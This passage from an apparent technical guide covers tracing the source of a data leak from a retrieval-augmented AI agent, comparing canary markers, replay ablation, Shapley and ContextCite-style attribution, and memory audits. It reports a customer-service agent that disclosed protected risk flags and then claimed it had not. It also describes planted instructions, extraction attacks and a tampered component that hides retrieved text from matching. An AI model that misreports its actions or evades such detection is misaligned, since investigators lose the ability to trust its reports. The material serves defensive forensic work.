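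Copies are harder to tell apart than versions. The copy in the meeting notes, MN-88, also scores 0.83, so comparing the sentences cannot break the tie. The rest of the answer sometimes can. For example, a remark that appears only in the notes would point to MN-88, but the Leeds answer contains none. The documents' edit histories can show that the sentence was in HR-214 first, which explains how it got into the notes but not which copy the model used.

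The team should therefore record both chunks as matches. If it named only HR-214, somebody would restrict that file, but the next employee could still retrieve the same sentence from MN-88. Other copies may exist outside the prompt, so the company will need to search the whole index when it removes the cause.

### Canary strings

A company can make matching easier by planting a canary string, a unique marker that makes any copy recognisable, in each version of a document in advance. If version 7 of HR-214 contained one random code and version 6 another, an answer that included either code would identify the document and the version.

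*ContextLeak* (2025) describes three kinds of marker: random characters, rare words, and false facts, such as a statement that the sun rises in the west. Random characters are the easiest to search for, but a model may garble them. The check in *AgentFairBench* (2026) therefore looks first for the exact marker, ignoring capitals and extra spaces, and then for near misses, by sliding a window along the text and counting the characters that would have to change. One wrong character in its 28-character marker still gives a similarity of 27/28, or 0.96.

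*Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents CanaryRAG, a defence that adds markers to chunks as the software assembles the prompt, leaving the stored documents unchanged. It stops the answer as soon as a marker appears in it. Xie and colleagues chose markers because similarity cannot distinguish permitted use from disclosure.

The design relies on ordinary answers omitting a meaningless marker that an attacker would get by making the model repeat everything. The Leeds answer was an ordinary one that restated a single sentence, so it would almost certainly have omitted the marker. Whoever copied that sentence into MN-88 would probably have omitted it too.

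Whether a planted marker appears in an output depends heavily on the output's form. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) planted markers in 3,000 artificial conversations, grouped the conversations by topic and published a summary of each group. Summaries that quoted examples exposed a marker in 50 of the 52 groups that had one. In Mehta's illustration of a summary made from keywords, the marker disappears but the topics remain, so a missing marker is no evidence that the content stayed secret. A marker that does appear proves that its text reached the output, but the team still has to find out what else the answer disclosed and whether the reader was entitled to it. Liu and colleagues accordingly classify such tests as evidence that a system used a document, separately from tests of what it disclosed.

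Marking the wording itself avoids the problem of a detachable code but requires rewriting the documents. *Rent-a-RAG* (2026) proposes such a method but rules it out for contracts, legal filings and other records whose exact wording matters, and a redundancy plan may well be one of these. Planting a false fact in the plan would be worse, since a personnel manager might act on an invented closing date.

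Markers and text comparison can both fail when a component has been tampered with, because that component can encode retrieved text so that matching finds nothing. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a model that can do this for *RAGLeak*.

### What a match leaves open

The team now has two matches, chunk 12 of HR-214 version 7 and chunk 3 of MN-88. Both contain the leaked facts, and both were in the model's context when it wrote the answer. They are strong candidates for the source, but a model does not take everything it writes from retrieved text.

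Xu and colleagues had people trace the statements in model answers to their origins. Of those statements, 87.0% came from the retrieved passages, 9.3% from earlier parts of the same answer, 3.1% from the model's own knowledge and 0.6% from the user's question. The study used ordinary questions about public facts, and an unannounced office closure is much less likely to be in a model's general knowledge. Even so, a match shows only that a chunk contains the content. To find out whether the model took the content from that chunk, the team has to run the prompt again without the chunk and see whether the sentence still appears.

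## Testing whether the matched chunk caused the leak

The security team needs replays to find out whether either matching chunk caused the leak. A replay runs the model again on the logged prompt, either unchanged or with parts removed.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named the general task context attribution. A context attribution method divides the retrieved text in a prompt into parts, such as documents or sentences, and scores each part by how much it led the model to write a particular statement. This is contributive attribution, which looks for the text that caused a statement. The team's matching so far is corroborative attribution, which looks for text that supports the statement.

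Matching and removal can point to different chunks. For example, an attacker might plant an instruction in a third chunk telling the agent to list every unannounced closure. Matching would miss that chunk because it shares no words with the Leeds sentence, but removing it might stop the leak. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted two kinds of instructions in prompts, their method ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

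### Leave-one-out and Shapley scores

Let N be the set of chunks in the prompt, and let v(S) be the share of replays that disclose the closure when the prompt contains only the chunks in the set S. The standing instructions and the question stay the same throughout. The simplest score for a chunk i is leave-one-out, the fall in the disclosure rate when the team removes that chunk and nothing else:

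LOO(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

The team replays the original Leeds prompt ten times, and eight of the answers disclose the closure, so v(N) is 0.8. It removes chunk 12 of HR-214 and still gets eight disclosures in ten. It puts that chunk back, removes the chunk from MN-88, and gets eight again. Each chunk therefore has a leave-one-out score of 0.8 − 0.8 = 0. When the team removes both chunks, none of the ten answers mentions the closure.

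Leave-one-out has cleared two chunks without which the leak does not happen. The Shapley score, which comes from game theory, avoids this by testing each chunk in the company of every possible set of others. Imagine adding the six chunks to an empty prompt one at a time and noting how much the disclosure rate rises when chunk i goes in. The Shapley score is the average rise over all 720 possible orders:

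Shapley(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that excludes i, |S| is the number of chunks in S, and n is 6. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the chunks in S come before i.

For the Leeds prompt, assume that the other four chunks make no difference in any combination. In half of the orders, HR-214 goes in before MN-88 and raises the rate from 0 to 0.8. In the other half, MN-88 is already there and HR-214 adds nothing. HR-214 therefore scores the average, 0.4, and by the same reasoning so does MN-88. The two scores add up to the whole effect, 0.8.

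Shapley scores also hide some information, so they aren't simply better. The table compares the Leeds result with the planted instruction, assuming that the agent discloses the closure only when the prompt contains both the fact and the instruction. The other four chunks stay in the prompt in every row.

| Chunks left in the prompt | Two copies of the fact | One fact, one planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
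| Both | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Only HR-214, chunk 12 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Only the other chunk | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Leave-one-out score of each | 0 | 0.8 |
| Shapley score of each | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The Shapley scores are the same in both columns, but removing one chunk would stop the leak in the right-hand column and have no effect in the left-hand one. A score of 0.4 does not mean that removing the chunk halves the leak. The team should report all four counts and treat any single score as a summary of them.

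Exact Shapley scores also require many runs. Six chunks form 64 possible sets, or 640 runs at ten replays each, and the 50 snippets that one AgenticRAG search can return form more than a quadrillion sets. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore limits the exact calculation to small numbers of documents. It also notes that a simplifying step in its method treats the documents as independent, which is unrealistic when a search has collected them for one question and their contents overlap. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) reduces the computation by sampling and by using a trained model to estimate the value of a set of sentences. For the Leeds prompt, matching has already picked out two suspects, so 40 replays are enough, ten for each of the four rows of the table.

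### Copies of the same fact

An investigator should expect duplicates. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about long documents with text, tables and charts, where people had marked the location of each answer. For about a fifth of the questions in one benchmark, a fact needed for the answer also appeared elsewhere in the document. Among questions about financial reports, this was true of 14 out of 26. A company's document store probably contains at least as much repetition, since it holds drafts, minutes and forwarded emails.

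They then took questions that a model had answered correctly from six pages containing a copy, and covered the marked passage with a grey box. Depending on the model, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct. When they covered every copy they knew of, 20% to 53% stayed correct. So for 41% to 56% of the correct answers, removing only one passage would have made it look unnecessary, even though the answer depended on the fact. The experiment used only 25 to 32 such questions per model, all chosen because they had copies, so it is weak evidence of how often the error occurs in ordinary use. But the effect appeared in all four models and was several times larger than that of covering the same area of random text.

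Yuan and colleagues point out that removing one passage shows whether the answer needed that passage, and removing every copy shows whether the answer depended on the fact, but that no combination of removals shows which copy the model read. The results would be the same whichever copy it was. The team can therefore say that HR-214 and MN-88 together caused the leak and that either would have been enough. It can't say which of them the agent copied from, but it doesn't need to know that to stop the leak.

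So the team should group the copies before testing anything, remove the whole group, and then put the copies back one at a time to check that each can cause the leak alone. Someone can find the copies among six chunks by reading them, but an agent's prompt may hold hundreds of pages, and then the search method matters. Yuan and colleagues tried accepting every passage that contained a key string, such as a percentage. This found 88% of the pages with copies, but only a quarter of the accepted pages had one. Asking a model to confirm each candidate raised the share of accepted pages that had a copy to 68%, but found only 55% of the pages with copies.

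Removing too much text can also distort the test. Masking everything with a key string covered three times as much of the page as masking confirmed copies, and it changed the outcome for 9.5% of the questions that had no copies, against 3.3%. A team investigating a leak might still start with the broad mask, because a missed copy can make the whole test look negative, and then restore passages until it finds the smallest group whose removal stops the leak.

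### Getting scores from fewer runs

Testing chunks one by one stops being practical when the parts are sentences, because an agent that opens a long file may put a thousand of them in the prompt. ContextCite, the method from the 2024 paper, was designed for this. It has four steps:

1. Remove a random half or so of the sentences, by keeping or dropping each one with equal probability.
2. Run the model on what is left and record the probability it gives to the original statement. The model does not have to write a new answer.
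3. Repeat this with different random removals, 32 times in the cheapest version.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the list of sentences kept. The weight of each sentence is its attribution score.

Two choices help ContextCite work with only 32 runs. It converts each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit and so suits a linear model better. It also fits the weights with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough to identify the two that mattered, while leave-one-out would have needed 98. On two small models and three benchmarks of question answering and summarising, ContextCite with 32 runs matched or beat leave-one-out, embedding similarity and two methods that use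 signals from inside the model.

A linear model assumes that the effects of sentences add up, which isn't true of copies. Leaving aside the logarithm and the LASSO penalty, the best linear fit to the left-hand column of the table gives each copy a weight of 0.4 and predicts a disclosure rate of 0.2 with neither copy, 0.6 with one and 1.0 with both. The real rates are 0, 0.8 and 0.8. Yuan and colleagues saw the same problem when they ran ContextCite on prompts with copies. The marked passage got about a third of its usual score, and its average rank among the passages fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The copies' scores added up to about what a single passage normally gets. An investigator who reads only the top few entries of the ranking could miss every copy.

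Later methods try to get the same information with fewer runs. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (Pan, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice of sentences as a bandit problem, like finding the best slot machine while playing the others as little as possible. Its method, CAMAB, estimates each sentence's weight and how uncertain that estimate is. Before each run, it draws a random weight for every sentence from those estimates and keeps the sentences whose draw is positive. It then updates the estimates with the result. Sentences with high estimated weights or uncertain estimates are included in more runs.

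CAMAB took up to 30% fewer runs than earlier methods for similar quality. With 40 runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several documents, removing CAMAB's top sentence lowered the log-probability of the answer by 0.52, compared with 0.43 for ContextCite's top sentence. Like ContextCite, CAMAB uses a linear model, but Pan and colleagues found that they could use its record of which sentences it had tested together to identify sentences that can substitute for one another, which a list of scores does not show. They also warn that CAMAB can settle on a poor solution if it stops exploring too early, so a team that can do more runs may get better results with the older methods.

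The other two methods use the model's internal computations. A transformer, the design behind current language models, has many attention heads, components that set how much weight to give each earlier word when the model produces the next one. Averaging these weights over all heads gives an attribution score with almost no extra computation, but the average works for some models and fails badly for others. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, addressed this by learning how much each head should count. Their method, AT2, runs 32 random removals on each of 2,000 training examples, 64,000 runs in all, and fits one coefficient per head to predict the removals' effects. After that, scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as good as those from many removals.

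For a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one attention head in layer 19 of the small model Phi-3.5-mini concentrated on the three distances in the text (27, 21 and 25), while heads in layers 6 and 25 attended to unrelated words. The learned coefficients favoured heads like the one in layer 19, and worked about as well when the training examples came from a different task. The results don't support using attention to show which of two copies the model read, because Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry checked AT2 against removals, which cannot tell copies apart.

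ARC-JSD, from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, goes back to removing one sentence at a time but uses more of what each run produces. At every word of the answer, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. ARC-JSD compares these probabilities with and without the sentence c, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), and adds up the differences over the answer's tokens r₁, r₂ and so on:

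score(c) = Σ JSD( P(rⱼ with the full context), P(rⱼ with c removed) )

The divergence measures how far each of two distributions lies from their average. It is 0 when they are identical and at most 1 bit. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that need several facts, ARC-JSD picked the correct sentence about 10.7% more accurately on average than competing methods. ARC-JSD needs one run per sentence, or about 94 for a typical MuSiQue prompt. That is more than the version of ContextCite with the fewest runs, but fewer than the 256-run version.

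Li and colleagues then applied the same comparison to the model's components, with and without the most important sentence. The attention heads and feed-forward blocks that changed most were mainly in the upper layers, although some feed-forward blocks in the middle layers mattered too. Feed-forward blocks process each word's representation separately after attention has gathered information from the other words. Switching off the components with high scores damaged the attribution more than switching off the rest, which is better evidence than the scores alone that the model uses those components to draw on retrieved text.

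They also suggest that when every sentence scores below about 0.02 bits, the investigator should report that the model used no evidence passage. This rule is sensible for a prompt without copies, but it could give the wrong result for the Leeds prompt, where removing either copy changes little while the other remains. The team might then wrongly conclude that the model already had the information about the closure.

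| Method | Model runs needed | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One per part | Answers only |
| Exact Shapley | One per possible set of parts | Answers only |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 | Token probabilities |
| CAMAB | 20 to 60 in most tests | Token probabilities |
| AT2 | 64,000 once, then less than one | The model's weights |
| ARC-JSD | One per sentence | Full token distributions |

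If the team measures disclosure by reading answers, it has to multiply the first two rows by the number of repeats. A company that uses a supplier's model through a paid service usually can't run AT2 or ARC-JSD. For a handful of matched chunks, plain removal is better anyway because anyone can check it.

### Narrowing a chunk to the words that matter

Chunk 12 has 1,200 characters, and the personnel department will want to know which ones to remove. RAGCharacter, which Cui and Liu built to trace planted falsehoods, narrows the search step by step. It needs only the logged prompt and the ability to run the model.

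It begins with a shortcut. It looks for the highest-ranked chunk that contains the bad answer word for word, masks just those words and replays once. If the bad answer disappears, the round is over. Otherwise it goes through these stages:

1. It masks whole chunks, one at a time, starting with those that contain the bad answer. It tests at most five and normally stops at the first whose removal works.
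2. It splits the most influential chunk into sentences and masks up to five of them in turn. If masking one sentence works, the search skips to bisection. If not, it keeps the best two.
3. It masks up to 12 shorter phrases, within those two sentences where possible.
4. It bisects the best span, repeatedly cutting it down while masking what remains still suppresses the bad answer. It stops after six cuts or at four characters.

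The tool keeps the final span masked and replays the prompt. If the bad answer persists, the tool starts another round from the masked prompt, up to three rounds in total. Each round needs at most 23 replays before bisection, so a full search takes roughly a hundred replays.

These repeated rounds could in principle handle the two Leeds copies by masking the sentence in HR-214 first and the one in MN-88 afterwards. But in the first round the other copy would still be there, so every removal would give the same result and the tool would have to break a tie to choose what to mask. Cui and Liu acknowledge that handling responsibility spread over several chunks is future work. The team can avoid the problem by masking MN-88 throughout while it searches HR-214, then doing the reverse. With MN-88 masked, removing chunk 12 stops the leak, as does removing the Leeds sentence, and bisection can begin.

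The span that bisection returns depends on what the team counts as the leak. If it counts any answer containing "28 February", the search may return only the date, and an agent given the chunk without the date could still say that the Leeds office is closing. In poisoning cases, a minimal span is useful because the rest of the passage is harmless. In a leak, the place, the date and the number of staff are each sensitive, so the team should run the search separately for each fact and combine the spans.

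Cui and Liu tested RAGCharacter on two question collections, Natural Questions and MS MARCO, with five kinds of poisoned text and six models. They used F1 to measure how well the characters it marked matched the planted ones. F1 combines precision (the share of marked characters that were planted) with recall (the share of planted characters that were marked). If the tool marked 80 characters, including all 60 that the attacker planted, it would score 0.86. Averaged over the models, RAGCharacter scored between 0.86 and 0.98 on Natural Questions, depending on the kind of poison, and between 0.69 and 0.96 on MS MARCO, where the retrieved passages are noisier.

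That was much better than tracing methods such as RAGForensics and RAGOrigin, which mark whole chunks and had F1 scores below 0.15 on Natural Questions. Marking a whole chunk to catch one short sentence guarantees a low F1, so the versions that Cui and Liu adapted to pick out phrases are a fairer comparison. The best of those scored 0.82 on the easiest kind of poison and much lower on the others.

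RAGCharacter finds one span by matching the bad answer to the text and another by masking text in its replay search. The F1 scores measure the matched span, so they are weaker evidence about the replay search than they seem. They show that the tool can locate a planted falsehood that the model repeated more or less literally. Planted falsehoods are convenient test cases because an attacker wrote them to be repeated, they contradict the other passages, and the experimenter knows exactly where they start and end. A leaked fact, however, is true, may have copies, and often comes out reworded.

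The team can reuse the fixed prompt, the large-to-small search order, the limit on replays, and the practice of checking whether the bad output persists rather than whether the answer is correct. It can't use the exact-wording shortcut because the agent reworded the Leeds sentence, so it has to supply the facts from its matching step instead.

### How replays mislead

A language model with some randomness in its settings can give different outputs for the same prompt. The Leeds prompt discloses the closure in about eight replays out of ten, so a single replay without a given chunk has about a one in five chance of not leaking, even if that chunk has no influence. RAGCharacter replays each masked prompt once. If a team tested five irrelevant chunks this way, there would be about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that masking at least one of them would appear to stop the leak.

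Ten replays per condition give much better but still rough estimates. If removing both copies had changed nothing, the chance of ten clean answers would be 0.2¹⁰, about one in ten million, so the removal clearly matters. But a true leak rate of 25% would also give ten clean answers about 6% of the time, so zero leaks out of ten doesn't show that the leak has stopped. The two results of eight out of ten are even less precise, since each is compatible with a true rate from about 49% to 94%. The team can be confident that neither chunk is essential, but these tests could easily miss a moderate difference between them.

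Setting the temperature to zero reduces the variation, but the test then no longer matches the conditions of the incident, and some services do not offer the setting. Yuan and colleagues had to run GPT-6.1 Sol without it, and the model switched between right and wrong answers on 3% of the control questions when given identical inputs.

Token probabilities avoid sampling. One run per version of the prompt gives the probability of the exact Leeds sentence, but that excludes other wordings the agent could use to disclose the closure. ContextCite calculates the probability of a statement given the answer so far, so if an earlier sentence has already mentioned the closure, a later one stays likely even after the team removes both chunks. The team should score the first sentence that discloses the closure, or let the model write the whole answer again.

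The supplier may also have replaced the model since the incident, so the team should first replay the prompt unchanged, using the dated version in the trace if the supplier still offers it. If only a newer version is available and it never discloses the closure even with both chunks present, removing them can't show anything, and the original leak remains unexplained. If it leaks at a similar rate, the removal test is valid for the new version and good evidence about the old one. Suppliers can make changes at any time, so alternating unchanged and edited prompts on the same day is safer than comparing today's results with last week's.

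A low leak rate on the unchanged prompt is no reason to doubt the employee. The incident was a single run, and a prompt that leaks once in twenty runs will still leak to someone. But with a low rate, the team needs many more replays to detect a difference between the unchanged and changed prompts.

Deleting chunk 12 also does more than remove the fact. It shortens the prompt by 1,200 characters, moves every later chunk forward and takes out whatever else the chunk said. A model might stop mentioning Leeds because the heading that made the plan relevant to the question has gone. Replacing the text with a visible marker keeps the layout but shows that something is missing, which may make the model more cautious. ContextCite deletes the text, while AT2 blocks the model's attention to it. None of these methods is neutral, so the team could try both deletion and a placeholder to see whether the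 results agree.

The test also needs a control that removes unrelated text of the same length. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, random masks changed the outcome for 3.7% to 10.1% of the correct answers. If deleting a random passage of HR-214 stops the Leeds leak as often as deleting the Leeds sentence does, the leak doesn't depend on that sentence in particular.

This test should replay the logged prompt without running the search again. Cui and Liu note that masking a few characters can change a chunk's tokens, embedding and search rank, so if the search reruns, a leak may vanish because the search no longer finds the chunk, not because the masked words caused the leak. The result of a replay applies to the logged prompt and doesn't show whether the fix would survive a new search. If the logged call could use tools, the team should also disconnect them, or a replay might email the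 closure to someone.

If a leak persists after the team has removed every known copy, the most likely explanation is another copy. When Yuan and colleagues masked the only known source, GPT-6.1 Sol still answered 19 control questions, and in 14 of those the fact was somewhere else in the input, such as in a figure. The team should reread the whole prompt, including the earlier conversation, before suspecting that the model already knew the fact.

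### What the model's own citations add

Many agents write citations next to their claims, but these can't replace the replays because the model generates the citations too. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) distinguishes a correct citation, whose source supports the claim, from a faithful one, whose source the model used. If a model remembers an answer from training and attaches a document that happens to confirm it, the citation is correct but not faithful.

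Albarede, Moreno and colleagues (2025) set out three increasingly strict conditions for a faithful attribution in *Jointly Generating and Attributing Answers using Logits of Document-Identifier Tokens*. The cited document must be in the prompt, it must support the statement, and the model must have relied on it causally when writing the statement. A team with a good trace can check the first condition by looking at the prompt and the second by matching the document against the statement. Only an intervention, such as removing the document, can test the third. They argue that citations a model writes itself are mostly justifications after the fact. Their alternative labels each document and uses the score the model gives each label as it writes, but it requires retraining the model, so it cannot help with a leak that has already happened.

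In one case from *ProvenAI* (2026), the documents a model cited differed from those that affected its output. Asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, the model correctly answered that both were American and cited exactly the two documents that the benchmark lists as support. The researchers then removed each of the ten retrieved documents in turn. Removing several of the uncited documents measurably changed the output, while removing one of the two cited documents barely changed it. This is one example, and a change in wording is weaker evidence of influence than a change of answer, but an audit of the citations alone would have found no problem.

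*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) names the two ways a model can misreport its sources. The model can omit a source that influenced its answer (an omission) or cite one that had no influence (a false attribution). Omissions are worse when investigating a leak because they can leave the real source in the index, while a false attribution sends the team to check a harmless file.

Removal is not always more reliable than the model's citation, however. Suppose the Leeds answer had cited MN-88. Removing MN-88 changes nothing, so a simple comparison would class the citation as false, although the model may well have copied the sentence from it. Yuan and colleagues describe an existing method that makes this mistake. It masks the passage a model cites and withholds the answer if the answer doesn't change. In cases with copies, one of their models still answered correctly 86% of the time after they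 masked the marked passage, so even with perfect citations such a method would have rejected most of its correct answers.

A citation is still worth logging. It may identify a file missing from the trace, and it shows which document the employee probably opened after reading the answer. If the answer had cited HR-214, the employee might also have read the rest of the redundancy plan.

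## Ruling out the model's weights, stored memory and earlier steps

When the security team removed both copies of the Leeds sentence, none of the ten replays mentioned the closure. The rest of the prompt and the model's weights stayed the same, so neither is likely to have supplied the sentence. In other leaks, the chunks in the prompt may contain no match, or the answer may keep disclosing the fact after the team has masked every known match. The text then probably reached the answer by another route.

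| Possible source | How to confirm or exclude it |
|---|---|
| Training data held in the weights | Compare the document's date with the end of the model's training; replay the prompt with no retrieved text |
| Long-term memory | Search the prompt for text that the memory feature inserted; ask the same question from an account with no history |
| Earlier turns of the conversation | Search them for the fact; replay the prompt without them |
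| A cached answer | Look for a run with an answer but no model call; open the trace of the run that first produced the answer |
| Another tool | Search the results of every tool call in the run |
| A summary by another agent | Find the model call that wrote the summary and search the prompt of that call |

Most of these checks involve searching the trace. The model can use text from a memory feature, a tool, an earlier turn or another agent only if that text is in the prompt, so a complete log of the prompt will contain it. A cached answer bypasses the model. Only the weights can supply a fact that appears nowhere in the prompt.

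Without searching the prompt first, an investigator can greatly overestimate how much leaked content came from the model's weights. In *Beyond Single-Turn Privacy*, Khaderi, Makhlouf and Zhioua (2026) tried to extract email addresses and phone numbers from three open models whose training data included the published emails of the energy company Enron. Their main attack opened with the header of a real Enron email, which contained addresses. Depending on the model, 29% to 53% of the matches in the main experiment were already in the input. They therefore counted an item as training data only if it was absent from the input. Under that rule, the Leeds sentence doesn't count as training data, because it appears in the prompt twice.

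### Asking the model where the text came from

A security officer might ask the agent for its source. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the reply. They gave four models a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as what the capital of France is. After each model answered, they asked it whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

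Between the two questions they edited the model's cache, the intermediate results it keeps for every word it has processed. Removing or replacing the document in the cache never changed the reply to the second question. Copying in the cached results for the first question and answer from a run with a different document changed the reply every time, even though the wording was identical. The reply therefore depends on what the model computed while answering the first question, not on looking at the document again.

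If an officer pastes the leaked answer into a new conversation and asks about its source, the computation that produced the answer is no longer available to the model. Replaying the whole logged conversation first would rebuild it, but the experiments do not establish how often the model's answers about the source would then be correct.

An agent can also misreport what it has just done. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a case found by the Singapore and Korean AI Safety Institutes. A customer-service agent noted that it must not reveal a customer's internal risk flags, then listed them in its message to the customer and reported that it had not revealed them. The leak was visible in the log of sent messages, but an investigator who relied on the agent's report would have missed it.

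### When the weights might hold the fact

The easiest check on the weights is to compare the document's date with the model's. If the personnel department wrote version 7 of HR-214 after the supplier finished the answering model, the weights cannot contain the closing date and the staff number from it. An older internal document is a risk mainly if the company has fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on its own files.

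If the dates leave room for doubt, the team replays the prompt without the retrieved text. Khaderi and colleagues found that adding retrieved passages reduced the disclosure of training data by 74% to 83% when the system cleared the conversation after each turn, and that random passages of the same length achieved nearly all of that reduction. Removing the retrieved text therefore makes memorised text more likely to appear than in the original run. If the fact still doesn't appear in many replays, the weights are an unlikely source. If it does, the team should replace the retrieved text with unrelated passages of the same length and see whether the fact appears at a similar rate.

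The replay should keep the earlier conversation, because with retrieval on, models that saw the full conversation disclosed 3.6 to 4.9 times as much training data as models that saw only the current turn. A single earlier turn produced about the full effect.

Khaderi and colleagues also tested whether retrieval makes a model leak more memorised text over a long conversation. They used three attacks that build up to a request, for example by naming an employee and then asking for that person's job, signature and phone number. Across three models, three attacks and three repeats, they found no evidence that retrieval increased leakage, and in 19 of the 27 comparisons it clearly reduced it. The retrieval store held only Wikipedia text with none of the contact details, so the result is not evidence that a store of personnel files would be safe. The models were also small and had no chat training.

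A fact in both the prompt and the weights is the hardest case. The weights act like another copy that nobody can mask, so removing the chunk changes little, just as removing one of the two Leeds copies did. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested four attribution methods in this situation: ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM.

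They built a test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity, each with six relevant passages. Three passages came from a collection on which they fine-tuned the models, and three from a collection they kept out of training. They could then run each method on a model before and after it had learned half of the material, and they knew which half. They repeated this with three open models and scored the methods in four ways:

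- **Quality before fine-tuning.** This combines the share of the accuracy gained from the full context that the top-ranked passages recover alone with the share lost when those passages are removed. With one Llama model, TracLLM's top passage recovered 0.50 and its removal cost 0.75, and the geometric mean of the two gives a score of 0.61.
- **Consistency.** This compares a method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning, with most weight on the top places. Identical rankings score 1.
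- **Preservation.** This is the harmonic mean of quality and consistency, so a method that ranks passages badly in the same way both times does not score well.
- **Source separation.** This is the share of passages that a method correctly labels as known from training or available only in the prompt. Guessing gives 0.5.

Consistency was only 0.34 to 0.56, so the rankings shifted a good deal once the models had learned some of the content. Source separation stayed close to 0.5 for every method and model, and the best result was 0.52.

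A passage matters less to a model that already knows its content, so perhaps its score should fall. Trinh and colleagues want the score to reflect the knowledge a passage carries, whether or not the model also learned it in training. On either view, an investigator who sees a score near zero for chunk 12 cannot tell from the score alone whether the chunk is irrelevant, the prompt contains a copy, or the weights do. The experiment used fine-tuning as a stand-in for ordinary training because the makers of these models do not publish their full training data, and facts learned through fine-tuning may behave somewhat differently.

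Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SMA*, are more optimistic about separating the sources. Their method needs no access to the model's internals, but the auditor must be able to switch retrieval on and off. It alters words in the question many times, watches how the answer changes, and estimates each word's influence by regression. It does this with and without retrieval. Words with a high influence score get the label "pretrained". For the others, a clear difference between the two conditions means "retrieved", and little difference means neither. (The printed rule has its two cut-offs the wrong way round, but this is evidently the intention.)

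The method beat five older ones in 11 of 12 comparisons, with accuracy between 0.57 and 0.86 across six models. These figures overstate its performance, because Sun and colleagues define accuracy as the similarity between the text they recovered and the text the system retrieved, rather than the share of labels that were right.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. SMA puts each item in exactly one class, so it has no label for a fact that is in both places. Trinh and colleagues built their test around such facts. For two of their four methods, they also compared each score with one from a run without context, but the labels were still no better than chance. Switching retrieval off shows whether the model can produce the fact without help. If it can, neither study gives a way to tell which source it used when the leak happened.

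Examining a model's internal states doesn't settle the source of a leak either. In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared nine models' internal states with and without a passage in the prompt. The difference helped to distinguish passages the models had trained on from those they had not, with scores from 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing. But they say this method detects exposure in training and does not certify the source of a single answer. Their labels are also doubtful, because they treated Wikipedia text from after February 2018 as unseen, and models released in 2024 had probably trained on some of it.

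For the Leeds sentence, the date check and the clean replays are enough. If a fact was once public, the team may have to report that both sources were available and that it can't tell which one the fact came from.

### Memory, earlier turns and cached answers

Many agents now keep long-term memory, which carries facts from one conversation to the next. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited this memory in ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They invented two people with 83 personal attributes each, gave the attributes unusual values that a model would not guess, and mentioned these details in ordinary conversations. Later they checked which of the details the systems repeated.

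They trace a value to long-term memory if it appears in the output but not in the current session, because it cannot have come from anywhere else. In one experiment, they had Gemini write emails to an outside recipient, and 31.9% of the tested disclosures occurred, with 59 of the 83 attributes leaking at least once. They had already filled the account with pasted text containing cues such as "remember", so the result shows that memory can leak but is weak evidence of how often this matters in an office.

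The list of memories that a product shows its user is incomplete, so an investigator can't rely on it to rule out stored memory. When the researchers asked about attributes one by one, they recovered on average 21 percentage points more of them than the visible lists showed. After ordinary conversations, Gemini and Copilot listed nothing, yet direct questions recovered about a third of the attributes from each. Deleting the memory and asking again is also unreliable, because all five products still disclosed some attributes after deletion. If the company runs its own agent and the trace marks which text came from memory, the logged prompt is better evidence.

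Whether the memory is private or shared also matters. One employee's store normally holds only what came up in that employee's conversations. If it contained the Leeds sentence, either the employee had typed it in, so the answer was not a leak, or an earlier answer had already leaked it. Memory shared by several users or agents is more dangerous, since the sentence could have arrived through someone entitled to see it. In each case, the team needs to find the run that wrote the memory entry to trace the sentence back to HR-214.

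Earlier turns work the same way. If the agent mentioned the closure two questions before, the leaked answer may repeat it, and the earlier run's trace is the one to investigate.

If the leaked answer came from a cache, the trace of the leaking run may contain no prompt. Some systems save money by reusing an old answer when a new question is similar enough. Suppose a personnel manager asks about next quarter and properly receives the Leeds sentence. If the cache doesn't separate answers by user, the employee who asks a similar question gets the manager's answer without any search. The trace should record the cache hit and the number of the original run. The team should also switch the cache off during its replays, because otherwise ten replays may all return the same cached answer.

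### Following a fact through many steps

Searching every tool result takes longer than it used to, because agents read a lot before they act. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) measured this on working software instead of scripted records. It gave agents 389 tasks, such as replying to a colleague, across six running services (a wiki, two chat systems, email, a social network and a calendar). The agents had to find the records themselves, and many records contained facts that the recipient should not get. The paper listed 1,175 of these protected facts, tracked which ones appeared in the tool results, and then checked whether the agent's final message or post disclosed any.

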